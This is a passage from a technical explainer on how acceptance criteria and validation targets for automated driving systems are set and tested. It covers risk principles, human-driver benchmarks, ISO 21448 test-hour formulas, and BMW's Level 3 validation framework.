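The same idea can apply to a single hazardous behaviour. In Betschinske and colleagues' interpretation of ISO's example of automatic emergency braking, developers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 700 billion kilometres and have 350,000 such collisions, they average one every 2 million kilometres. The system may then brake without cause at most once every 2 million kilometres. This limit is strict in that not every needless braking causes a crash, but generous in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end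 collision by a human driver.

For the highway system, the human rate is 6 deaths per 100 million hours. A safety factor of 2 lowers the limit to 3, so the system passes and the developers may stop. The principle does not specify how large the factor should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report in which Kalra and Groves made a case for release at 10% better than human drivers. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people found a system tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable if it was a hundred times as safe. The highway system is three times as safe, so it would meet the 10% threshold but fall short of the level people in that study found tolerable.

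### Effectively no fleet incidents

The other principles allow a rate of harm that looks tiny to one driver but produces deaths across a fleet. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a conference talk, contrasts this with the field record of mature safety-critical car systems. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a fleet that drives 100 million hours has an expected 0.1 deaths and a probability of at least one death of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Developers who follow the principle of "effectively no fleet incidents" set the rate so low that they expect no critical event during the product's lifetime.

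With 2 expected deaths, the highway system has an 86% probability of causing at least one. To hold that probability to 5%, the manufacturer could accept only about 0.05 expected deaths. The system's expected toll is 40 times that limit, although it would cause four fewer deaths than human drivers over the same 100 million hours.

This calculation simplifies the method, because Fraunhofer prefers to count violations of safety goals, the top-level safety requirements in ISO 26262, instead of deaths. Developers weight each violation by how critical it is. In the simplest scheme, a violation of a grade D goal counts as 1, grade C as 0.1 and grade B as 0.01. The grades reflect worst cases more than averages, so experts may need to refine the weights. If they have no sound basis for doing so, the method might not be usable.

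The limit also depends on sales. A manufacturer that sells ten times as many cars needs a rate ten times lower, although selling more cars does not increase the risk to each owner. This makes sense for a company that expects a single fatal crash to end the product. It is less convincing as a measure of what society should accept, because it could block a system that would save lives.

### Five verdicts on one system

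The table compares the original design with the same system plus the €80 radar, which prevents one of the two deaths.

| Principle | Benchmark | Limit (deaths per 100 million hours) | Original design: 2 deaths | With radar: 1 death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALARP** | Cost of the next measure | None | Not yet acceptable | Acceptable if other measures cost grossly more than they are worth |
| **GAMAB** | Previous highway system | 1.5 | Fails | Passes |
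| **MEM** | Lowest death rate of any age group, 400 hours of use a year | 2.5 | Passes | Passes |
| **Positive risk balance** | Human drivers, safety factor of 2 | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| **Effectively no fleet incidents** | 5% chance of a death in the fleet | 0.05 | Fails | Fails |

If developers may choose any principle, they can choose one that their system already meets. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report that the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA led for the UK Department for Transport, recommends against a universal threshold and would let manufacturers argue case by case from ALARP, GAMAB or positive risk balance. A regulator can still reject a weak argument, but first has to notice that another principle would have given a different answer.

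Combining a ceiling with ALARP would remove much of this freedom. Positive risk balance would rule out a system more dangerous than human drivers, however costly the improvements, and ALARP would oblige developers to fit the €80 radar even though the system already met the ceiling. The German commission wanted something similar. As Burton notes, it also called for avoiding accidents as far as "practically possible", which a simple comparison with human drivers leaves out.

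### Which human driver?

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to obtain because national statistics cover all drivers. But those statistics also include drunk drivers, old cars, country roads and snow, which a new car on a highway in good weather largely avoids. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A developer who compares a highway system with the average for all roads could make it look safer by a similar factor without improving it.

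Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* that criteria often rest on crash averages that ignore the ODD and driver characteristics, and that results can change drastically once developers include them. A fair comparison with human drivers uses the same roads, weather and times of day. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) does this with US crash data, but it could compare only 828 of the 2,450 ADS incidents it had collected because the human data end in 2024.

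Comparing a system with human drivers in the same conditions can make the criterion stricter when developers restrict the system to reduce its risk. Werling and colleagues point out that human drivers may also have fewer accidents in the narrower ODD. If the invented system stops operating in rain, its rate may fall from 2 to 1.5 deaths while the human benchmark falls from 6 to 4. The system would then be safer, but its margin over human drivers would be smaller.

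The vehicle used for comparison matters too. Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for a case in which cars with an ADS have 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet, but only because they also have automatic emergency braking. Switching on the ADS makes these cars more dangerous. The subsidy shows up when the car with its ADS on is compared with the same car with a human driver and all its other safety equipment.

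Even with matching roads and cars, the developers must decide which drivers to include in the comparison. Suppose that, in the invented case, the average driver causes 6 deaths per 100 million highway hours, sober drivers cause 3.5, and careful and competent drivers cause 1. The system, which causes 2, is safer than the average driver by more than the required factor of 2. It is also safer than sober drivers, but by less than that factor, and it is twice as dangerous as careful and competent drivers.

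There is a good case for using the average driver as the benchmark. If the system replaces a cross-section of drivers, its effect on road deaths depends on how those people drive. Requiring it to match the best of them would delay a system that would save lives. But the people who switch it on may not be a cross-section. A careful driver who does so doubles the risk to themselves and everyone nearby, without having agreed to offset someone else's drunk driving. Developers should at least also report how the system compares with careful drivers, to show who gains and who loses.

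That is difficult in practice, because crash databases seldom identify careful drivers. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, gave 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an example of an acceptance criterion. Guidance from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, explains that this figure comes from aggregated data on EU road accidents. It does not reflect the performance of competent and careful drivers, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider data on those drivers where available. The highway system would meet the criterion, since its rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is one fifth of that figure.

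Developers must also decide which crashes to count. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Koopman and Widen want an ADS to do better than human drivers both on crashes for which it is at fault and on all crashes. In their example, other cars hit robotaxis from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind is to blame each time, but the robotaxis' unexpected braking may be part of the cause. Counting only crashes in which the ADS was at fault would hide the problem.

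### When a better average hides a worse risk

Koopman and Widen regard positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient, because total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that people might reject a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In their own hypothetical case, deaths fall by half, but everyone the vehicles harm is a child getting on or off a school bus.

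The highway system could have the same flaw. Suppose 5.5 of the 6 deaths human drivers cause are of people in vehicles and 0.5 are of road workers, while the system causes 1 death in each group. Total deaths fall by two thirds, but the risk to road workers doubles. Burton gives a similar example, a system that is more likely to misclassify highway construction workers. He doubts that courts or society would tolerate it, even though there are no workers on most of the kilometres driven.

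Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average safety record should not excuse an ADS that runs a red light and kills someone, since a person who has saved many lives is still liable for doing the same. In another of their hypothetical cases, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. The developers could prevent those deaths by making the vehicles stop.

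The main reply is that refusing any transfer of risk can also lead to deaths. In Goodall's case, keeping the vehicle off the road to protect 100 pedestrians means that 1,000 car occupants die. Koopman and Widen accept that their limits may reduce the technology's benefit. Their position is strongest when developers can correct the problem at reasonable cost, because the developers then don't have to choose between the two groups. It is weaker when no correction exists, since car occupants also have a claim to protection. But pedestrians and road workers did not choose the system and get little from it, which is a reason to give more weight to an increase in their risk.

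British workplace safety practice has an intermediate rule for measures that move a risk from one group to another. If the new risk comes from the same hazard as the old one, as when a ventilator blows fumes out of a factory and towards the neighbours, HSE subtracts it from the measure's benefit. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the company must reduce it to ALARP separately, and should not introduce the measure if the new risk is still greater than the risk it prevents. A developer could use this rule for a swerve that protects passengers from falling ice but endangers a car in the next lane.

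### ISO's two-part condition

ISO 21448 partly answers the objection. According to Putze and colleagues, developers must keep the residual risk below the acceptance criteria and also rule out unreasonable risk to particular road users in every scenario they know of. For the highway system, the total of 2 deaths would meet a criterion of 3. But if the developers know that the system often fails to recognise road workers in reflective clothing, they must also show that this scenario is not an unreasonable risk to the workers.

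This covers the clearest cases, such as the school bus and the stop sign, provided that the developers know about them. It covers others less well:

- The protection for specific road users applies to known scenarios only. If the developers have never tested the system near road workers, they may not know that it endangers them.
- ISO does not define "unreasonable" for a group. A developer could argue that 1 death of a road worker in 100 million hours is reasonable, even though human drivers cause half as many.
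- Harm to a group can be spread across many scenarios. If cyclists face a slightly higher risk in each of fifty situations, none of the fifty may look unreasonable, but their total risk may have risen substantially.

The condition is also part of the analysis before testing. ISO lets developers judge risk qualitatively in that analysis, so they may rule out unreasonable risk to a group by expert judgement alone.

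Developers could close much of the gap by setting a separate criterion for each group they can identify, such as pedestrians, cyclists, road workers and vehicle occupants. This would add up the fifty small risks to cyclists and expose the doubled risk to road workers. It would need more data, because deaths within a small group are rarer than deaths overall, and rarer events require more testing. A reviewer could still check the estimates before release and the records afterwards.

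### A budget for each kind of harm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Swedish research institutes and vehicle companies, proposes a way to organise such limits. It is intended as an alternative to the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, which requires developers to list the situations a vehicle may meet. For an ADS, these situations are practically endless and depend partly on the system's own decisions.

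In the Quantitative Risk Norm, developers first define classes of consequence, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. The classes can also include events that hurt nobody, such as forcing a pedestrian to jump aside. The developers then divide all possible incidents into types by who is involved and how fast the impact is. Each type receives its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal. The developers check, for every class *j*, that the contributions from all incident types *k* stay within the budget:

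Σₖ f(j, k) < f(acceptable, j)

Suppose a city system has only two types of incident, slow and fast collisions with pedestrians. The budget per 100 million hours is 50 light injuries, 18 moderate injuries and 3 deaths. In an illustration by Warg and colleagues, 70% of collisions below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Assume that faster collisions cause 30% light injuries, 50% moderate injuries and 20% deaths. The developers first allow 50 slow and 10 fast collisions:

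| | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 slow collisions** | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| **10 fast collisions** | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| **Budget** | 50 | 18 | 3 |

Moderate injuries exceed their budget. The developers could reduce slow collisions to 40, which would lower moderate injuries to 17 and leave 2 deaths. Or they could halve fast collisions to 5, which would lower moderate injuries to 17.5 and leave 1 death. Both options meet the norm, so a developer who wants to prevent the most harm needs another criterion to choose between them.

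One advantage is that developers can define the incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. They can then show that their safety goals are complete without listing every scenario. They still need scenarios to find out whether the system meets those goals, so unknown hazards remain a problem for testing. A second advantage is that one budget covers every cause of harm, including broken hardware, software errors and sensor limitations.

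The norm does not by itself protect particular groups. Warg and colleagues warn that developers could meet a low limit on deaths while allocating all the permitted deaths to collisions with children, if these were harder to avoid than collisions with adults. They consider this hardly acceptable. But unlike a single average, the norm requires developers to state how much harm they allow for each type of incident, so a reviewer can see such an allocation if the types distinguish children from adults.

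Warg and colleagues do not specify the size of the budgets. They say that the risk must not exceed what society and customers will accept, and that the norm should not contradict the state of the art. Developers could derive the figures from any of the principles, for example by dividing the human rate for each class by a safety factor. The proposal may be controversial because a company would have to state how many people its vehicles may kill or injure per hour of operation. Warg and colleagues reply that current standards already imply such frequencies through their safety grades, but less openly, which can hide weaknesses.

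## How much testing shows that the risk is low enough?

An acceptance criterion limits harm, for example in deaths per hour, but a test fleet may drive for years without a death even if its system exceeds that limit. Developers therefore convert the criterion into a validation target that they can check before release. Annex C of ISO 21448 gives a non-binding example of the conversion.

Under positive risk balance with a safety factor of 2, the invented highway system could cause up to 3 deaths per 100 million hours. Its developers allot one of those deaths to unnecessary braking, in which the car brakes hard on a clear road and the vehicle behind runs into it. The accepted rate of harm for this behaviour is therefore 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

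### From accepted harm to hours of driving

Most unnecessary braking kills nobody. ISO takes this into account by splitting the accepted rate of harm A into four factors:

A = R · P(E | HB) · P(C | E) · P(S | C)

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB). The other factors are probabilities, with these invented values:

- P(E | HB) is the probability of exposure, here that another vehicle is close behind when the car brakes: 0.1.
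- P(C | E) is the probability that control fails, so that the driver behind cannot avoid a collision: 0.1.
- P(S | C) is the probability of the severe outcome, here that someone dies in the collision: 0.01.

Solving for R gives 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the system may brake without cause at most once every 10,000 hours.

To find out how long the fleet must drive, ISO assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution. This means that they happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate and never two at once. The probability of driving τ hours without an event is then e^(−Rτ). The longer the fleet drives without one, the harder it is to explain the result by luck. Developers choose a confidence level α and drive until the probability of such luck, for a system exactly at the limit, has fallen to 1 − α:

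τ = −ln(1 − α) / R

For 95% confidence, the fleet needs about 30,000 hours without an unnecessary braking, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Fifty cars driving 12 hours a day would take 50 days. If the developers tested the limit on deaths directly, they would need about 300 million hours without a death, which would take the same fleet almost 1,400 years. The 10,000-fold reduction comes entirely from the three probabilities, so an error in any of them changes the validation target by the same factor.

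The best-known direct calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows why developers cannot treat the vehicle as a closed box and simply count crashes before release, a problem that Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap". A large commercial fleet could drive that far, but only after the release that the test was meant to justify.

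### What it means to pass

At a 95% confidence level, a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck in 5% of tests, and a worse one would pass less often. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Betschinske and colleagues stress that such a test limits how often bad systems pass but does not show how good a particular system is.

A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the highway system brakes without cause half as often as the limit allows, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an event. Developers can improve its chances by driving longer and allowing one or two events. With one event allowed, the condition becomes e^(−Rτ)(1 + Rτ) = 0.05, which requires about 47,400 hours of driving.

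| Events allowed | Hours needed at 95% confidence | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| **1** | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| **2** | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

Developers have to fix the number of allowed events before they start. Suppose they plan an event-free test, see one unnecessary braking after 20,000 hours, and then extend the test to 47,400 hours. A system exactly at the limit would now pass in 7.6% of cases instead of 5%. The correct response to the event is to declare the test failed, modify the system if the event was serious enough, and begin again. Even then, a system that stays exactly at the limit after each modification has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests.

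The confidence level matters as much as the number of events. At the 67% used in ISO's example, the highway system would need only 11,100 hours. At 99% it would need 46,100, about 4.2 times as many. (Betschinske and colleagues put the factor at 4.6, which does not fit the formula.) ISO 21448 requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no figure, so lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to shorten a test. Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that proposes this, and they warn that doing it without a good reason could look like negligence and would contradict ALARP. Reviewers should check the confidence level first, because a report of "no events in 11,100 hours" may seem to show more than it does.

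### Three objections to the formula

Putze and colleagues accept the idea of splitting the accepted rate, but they found three mistakes in how ISO does it.

ISO's last factor, the probability of a severe outcome, is conditioned only on control having failed. It should also depend on the exposure and the hazardous behaviour, because collisions after hard braking on a highway may be worse than the average rear-end collision. If 5% of these highway collisions are fatal instead of 1%, the permitted rate of unnecessary braking falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the required test grows from 30,000 to 150,000 hours.

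ISO's equation also does not add up the risks from different causes of the same harm. It links one hazardous behaviour to one harm. For example, people might also die in rear-end collisions because the system changes lanes too slowly or stops on the highway. If developers gave each of the three behaviours the full allowance of 10⁻⁸, the total could reach three times the accepted rate. If they divide the allowance equally, they need about 90,000 event-free hours for each behaviour, although the same hours can count for all three.

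The third objection is that the probabilities depend on the system. ISO treats them as "known from field data", but most of that data comes from other vehicles. A system that mistakes reflections from nearby trucks for obstacles will brake without cause mainly in dense traffic, so a vehicle might be close behind it in half of those cases rather than a tenth. The developers would then have to test for five times as long, and they could not learn the higher probability from data on human drivers.

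The third objection is the most serious for an ADS. Engineers can correct the conditions and add the missing terms on paper, but they have to study the system itself to find out how its driving affects the probabilities.

The correction that Putze and colleagues propose extends their sum over known chains of trigger T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E. For a harm H of severity S, it becomes:

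P(H, S) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T) · P(S | H, E, B, T)

Each probability is now conditional on everything before it in the chain. With a single chain, the formula resembles ISO's equation but includes the conditions that ISO's equation omits.

The example of ice on a truck shows why the sum matters. Leaving severity aside, suppose the system meets a truck carrying loose ice 10⁻³ times per hour and follows too closely in half of these cases, and the ice falls in one in a thousand of those. If falling ice then injures someone 2% of the time, this chain contributes 10⁻³ × 0.5 × 10⁻³ × 0.02 = 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour. In the other chain, ice falls 10⁻⁶ times per hour and the system starts an inadequate swerve in 20% of cases. A vehicle in the next lane blocks the swerve half the time, and the ice injures someone in 10% of those cases, which also gives 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour.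 Each chain alone meets a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but their sum of 2 × 10⁻⁸ exceeds it.

The sum counts the overlap between chains twice. Developers can subtract this overlap, but they then have to estimate how often the chains coincide, which takes more testing. Putze and colleagues also conclude that a single validation target is not enough. Developers must validate every probability they insert for their own system, or explain why they can take it from elsewhere.

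Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, rates three sources of data by which of the probabilities they can supply:

| Source | Trigger occurs | Dangerous behaviour follows | Hazardous event follows | Someone is hurt | Injury has a given severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic data** | No | No | Yes | Yes, with reservations | Yes, with reservations |
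| **Test track** | No | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| **Simulation** | No | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |

None of the three shows how often the system will encounter the trigger. The obvious remaining way to find out is to drive the system itself on the roads where it will operate, so the correction reduces the need for road driving but does not remove it.

### Automatic emergency braking

ISO's fullest example is a driver assistance system, the automatic emergency brake. It uses invented figures for human driving of 350,000 rear-end collisions in 700 billion kilometres, or one every 2 million kilometres. The system may therefore brake unnecessarily at most once in 2 million kilometres.

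The statistics are uncertain, so ISO suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter. Developers can also apply a safety factor and adjust for collisions in which the human driver in front had good reason to brake. If the driver had good reason in half of the 350,000 collisions, 175,000 remain for the comparison, and the limit becomes one unnecessary braking in 4 million kilometres.

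By the same formula, a limit of one event per 2 million kilometres requires about 6 million event-free test kilometres at 95% confidence, or 2.2 million at ISO's 67%. A manufacturer can drive that far, but at considerable cost.

The developers can relax the limit by accounting for the probabilities of exposure and failed control. If only 1 unnecessary braking in 100 leads to a collision, the system can be allowed to brake without cause once every 20,000 kilometres, and 60,000 kilometres of testing without such an event are enough. But a driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would then experience a needless emergency stop about every 16 months. Few customers would accept that, so for some functions comfort requires a stricter limit than safety does.

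The example works because a driver is in charge and the system acts only rarely. An ADS drives all the time and can cause harm in many ways, with nobody watching the road. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the method for emergency braking would give an impracticable target at higher levels of automation. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 nevertheless suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. If that is right, most of the evidence for a Level 3 system has to come from other sources.

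### Ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests without weakening the result. They asked whether testers can calculate the reduction in testing, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing, and how much testers must know about the system's internal workings. They describe their ratings as subjective, and Continental funded the work.

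| Method | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Splitting the acceptance criterion** | Allows for hazardous behaviour that harms nobody | Developers may overlook dependencies between the factors |
| **Splitting the hazardous behaviour** | Measures a more frequent precursor | The link between precursor and behaviour may change with the system |
| **Redundant channels** | Sets a weaker target for each channel | Channels can fail together |
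| **Lower confidence** | Shortens the test directly | Weakens the claim |
| **Sequential testing** | Lets developers evaluate results as they arrive | Its guarantee is easy to lose through wrong settings |
| **Bayesian statistics** | Adds earlier evidence | No standard way to weigh that evidence |
| **Demanding routes** | Meets difficult conditions more often | No method yet for converting the result to normal driving |
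| **Extreme value analysis** | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how developers measure closeness to a crash |
| **Replay of recorded drives** | Reuses old data | No validated way to adapt the data to new sensors |
| **Scenario-based testing** | Tests selected situations instead of distance | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

They concluded that all ten had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that no alternative could fully replace road driving. The three with no major missing links are splitting the acceptance criterion, using redundant channels, and sequential testing, but even these lack guidance and worked examples.

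Splitting a hazardous behaviour into the steps that lead to it can shorten testing. An emergency brake acts without cause only after its software wrongly predicts a collision, and most wrong predictions never lead to braking. If the highway system may brake without cause 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and at most 1 wrong prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, it may make one wrong prediction every 10 hours. A test fleet could check this quickly. For example, 30 wrong predictions in 500 hours would show, with 97.5% confidence, that the rate is low enough.

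But the developers also have to show that at most 1 wrong prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. For that they need about 3,700 wrong predictions, none of which leads to braking, again at 97.5% confidence so that the two results together give 95%. At the observed rate, the fleet would have to drive about 61,000 hours to collect them, twice as long as the original test. The method saves driving time only if the wrong predictions come from somewhere else, such as recordings from an earlier system. The developers must then show that the new software makes the same kinds of wrong prediction on the old recordings as on new ones, and there is no established way to do so.

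Sequential testing lets developers continue after an event instead of starting again. They repeatedly compare how well the results so far fit an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, and stop as soon as one fits much better. But the method rarely reduces the testing needed when no events occur. At 99% confidence, it can do so only if developers accept a more than 92% risk of failing a system that should pass. Betschinske and colleagues also criticise one published application of the method because its settings no longer guarantee that systems worse than the limit will usually fail.

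Extreme value analysis lets engineers estimate crash risk without waiting for crashes. They measure how close each encounter the fleet records came to a crash, for example by the time left before impact, and extrapolate to estimate how often crashes would occur. In studies by Åsljung and colleagues, the estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a conventional test, but they varied greatly with the choice of measure. Time to impact may work for rear-end collisions but miss the risk that a car never detects a pedestrian, since near misses may not precede that failure.

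Engineers who test on demanding routes need to convert the results to what customers will experience. If the fleet drives through tunnels ten times as often as customers will, they can count each event in a tunnel as a tenth of an event. This correction works if tunnels in general cause the events, but it will be wrong for other tunnels if the cause is old lamps that happen to be common in the chosen ones.

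Scenario-based testing has the most support among researchers. To produce a risk figure, testers can list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how often each occurs per hour, simulate the system in each, and add up the expected harm. The figure depends on whether the list is complete and the simulation is accurate. Testers also sample only some values, such as cut-ins at 10 and 20 metres, and assume that the system behaves similarly in between. Betschinske and colleagues report that this assumption does not hold in general.

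### The framework behind BMW's Level 3 system

Werling and colleagues show how a manufacturer can combine several of these methods. Their framework supported the development, release and regulatory approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in traffic jams on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show the car's actual risk.

In one example, the vehicle ahead steers around another stopped between two lanes. If the BMW kept going straight, it would hit the stopped vehicle. The BMW meets this situation once every 50 hours, and 1 such collision in 10 is fatal. If the developers accept 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this scenario, the system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the encounters, or 1 in 2 million. Showing this for the car as a whole would take about 2 million successful trials, far too many for a test track.

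The developers therefore use three separate channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, and the car brakes when at least two of them request it. They can test each channel on its own. In a similar example with pedestrians, the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 people. Adding one miss to each count for caution gives failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To support the same figure by testing the whole system, the developers would need about 100,000 faultless trials. About 2,450 faultless trials of each channel would be enough to support the stricter limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, because 3 × (1/2,450)² is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

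The result depends on the channels failing independently. If 1 encounter in 1,000 is so difficult that each channel has an even chance of failing, at least two channels fail in half of these encounters. The resulting failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 45 times the calculated one. Each channel would fail because of this weakness only once in 2,000 encounters on average, so 1,000 trials might not reveal it. As a realistic cause, Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background.

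Much of the framework therefore deals with shared causes, and this is where the experiments, field data and expert judgement come in:

- Experts list the conditions that could affect each sensor, such as rain, speed or the angle of the stopped vehicle, and decide which dependencies the model should include.
- Engineers vary these conditions on a test track to find out which ones matter. In the paper's example, 100 runs that changed one condition at a time showed two influences. A design with 96 runs that covered all 16 combinations also showed that the vehicle's angle mattered, especially at higher speeds.
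- Cars that customers already drive supply data on how often a scenario occurs and in what form. Because they carry older sensors, a smaller fleet with the new sensors has to measure how well the system performs.

These findings go into a Bayesian network, a model that records which quantities influence which others. For example, rain shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. A model that treated the two effects as unrelated would underestimate the number of crashes.

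A computer then simulates the scenario many times. In each run, it draws values for speed, position and sensor error, calculates whether and how fast the car hits the obstacle, and looks up the probability of injury. In the example, 100,000 runs gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The human rate in the example was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the risk from this one scenario was about seven times the limit for the whole system.

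The next step is sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each input contributes to the result. Here the car's speed contributed most to the risk, while more precise control of the car would have reduced it little. The developers rejected a lower top speed because it would have made the function available too rarely. They also kept the delay in the sensors' response because it prevents false braking. Most of the stopped vehicles were trying to leave a slower lane, so the developers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it.

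The developers repeat the simulation after each change. Werling and colleagues report that the estimated risk usually falls from round to round but sometimes rises when real data replace an early assumption. The developers stop when the models include all relevant evidence and the total estimated risk over all scenarios meets the acceptance criterion.

The framework's simulation leaves out software errors, because engineers have no generally accepted way to estimate how often software fails. The developers instead follow the strict procedures of ISO 26262 and assume that the remaining errors are rare enough. The total also leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of. The accuracy of the calculation depends on hundreds of judgements about which conditions matter. Sensitivity analysis helps to find the important conditions, but only among those that the experts included.

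### Evidence from earlier systems

The test in Annex C does not take into account what developers know about the system before testing. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior, a distribution that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the system meets the limit, which a conventional test does not provide.

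The choice of prior can greatly change how much testing is needed. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the highway system needs the same 30,000 event-free hours, because ISO took its formula from a Bayesian derivation by Littlewood and Wright (1997). With Jeffreys' prior, which is also common, it would need only about 19,200 hours. Statisticians generally regard Jeffreys' prior as neutral too, but it gives more weight to very low rates. Changing the prior would save the developers 10,800 hours of driving without teaching them anything more about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

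A shorter test is justified only if the prior contains real evidence. For example, an earlier version of the highway system drove 20,000 hours without braking unnecessarily. The developers consider the two versions similar and count each old hour as half an hour. They therefore start with the equivalent of 10,000 event-free hours and need only 20,000 more.

ISO 21448 allows developers to use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but there is no standard method for deciding how much weight to give it. Until there is one, Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior, which gives that knowledge no weight. This is sensible for the final argument for release, where an optimistic prior could hide a weak test. It is less convincing for planning, since a developer who ignores a predecessor's record of unnecessary braking in tunnels will waste time rediscovering the problem. Evidence of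 problems in an earlier system should also count in full, because the cautious choice is then also the one the evidence supports.

Werling and colleagues also use a flat prior, but to estimate an average failure rate for use in the simulation. After 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure, their estimate is (0 + 1) ÷ 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The true rate has a 37% chance of being higher. The 95% upper limit from the same data is three times as high, at 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour. A reviewer comparing two companies' failure rates needs to know which figure each company reported.

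### After a software change

Test results apply to the version the fleet drove. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change in a system's structure or functions can change its behaviour considerably, so earlier results may no longer be representative. Taken strictly, this means the highway system would need another 30,000 hours of testing after every update.

Manufacturers avoid much of this by recording what the sensors detect during test drives and running new software on the recordings. BMW's engineers did the same with their test-track experiments and also recorded the objects' true positions, so they could evaluate each new version without repeating the experiments. Betschinske and colleagues consider replay a substitute for new road tests if engineers have validated the method and changed only the software.

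Recordings made with one camera setup do not show what a camera with a different resolution or position would have seen. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert existing recordings into the data that new sensors would have produced, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of the method. Recordings also become outdated as traffic changes. For example, those made before electric scooters became common contain few of them.

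Replay has two further weaknesses. The first is that the other road users in a recording cannot react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, the other cars carry on as before, and from that moment the recording no longer shows what would have happened. This matters little for an emergency brake, because engineers mainly want to know whether it would have acted. But an ADS drives continuously, so they need a simulation in which other road users react, and they have to show that those reactions are realistic.

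The other weakness appears when engineers reuse the same recordings. Suppose the fleet records one unnecessary braking in 30,000 hours, caused by a metal bridge. The engineers correct the software, replay all the recordings and find no events. This shows that they fixed the problem with that bridge and caused no new ones on those roads. The replay does not count as 30,000 new event-free hours, because they chose the correction to fit the recordings. Werling and colleagues therefore insist on separate data for validation and recommend restricting the development team's access to that data. Each time the engineers learn from a validation recording, they need a recording of new driving to replace it.

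The amount of new driving an update requires should depend on what the update could affect. After a change to the display, the developers can argue that the braking results still hold. If they retrain the neural network that detects obstacles, they cannot easily say which situations it now handles differently, so they have much less reason to rely on the old results. A company that updates its software every month cannot finish a 50-day road test on any version, so its case for each release rests largely on replay, simulation and the argument that earlier evidence still applies. A reviewer needs to examine that argument as closely as the number of test hours.

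## When can the search for unknown hazards stop?

Developers who have fixed every hazard they found still do not know how many they missed. After a hundred fixes, they may be close to finished or still near the start, depending on how many causes of dangerous behaviour the system has and how often it encounters each one.

### Few common causes or many rare ones

Suppose two companies each test a highway driving system that brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours. In one system, ten triggering conditions cause the braking, and the test fleet meets each of them once every 10,000 hours on average. In the other, 10,000 conditions cause it, and the fleet meets each once every 10 million hours. Each company drives 100,000 hours, records about 100 unnecessary brakings and successfully fixes every cause it has seen.

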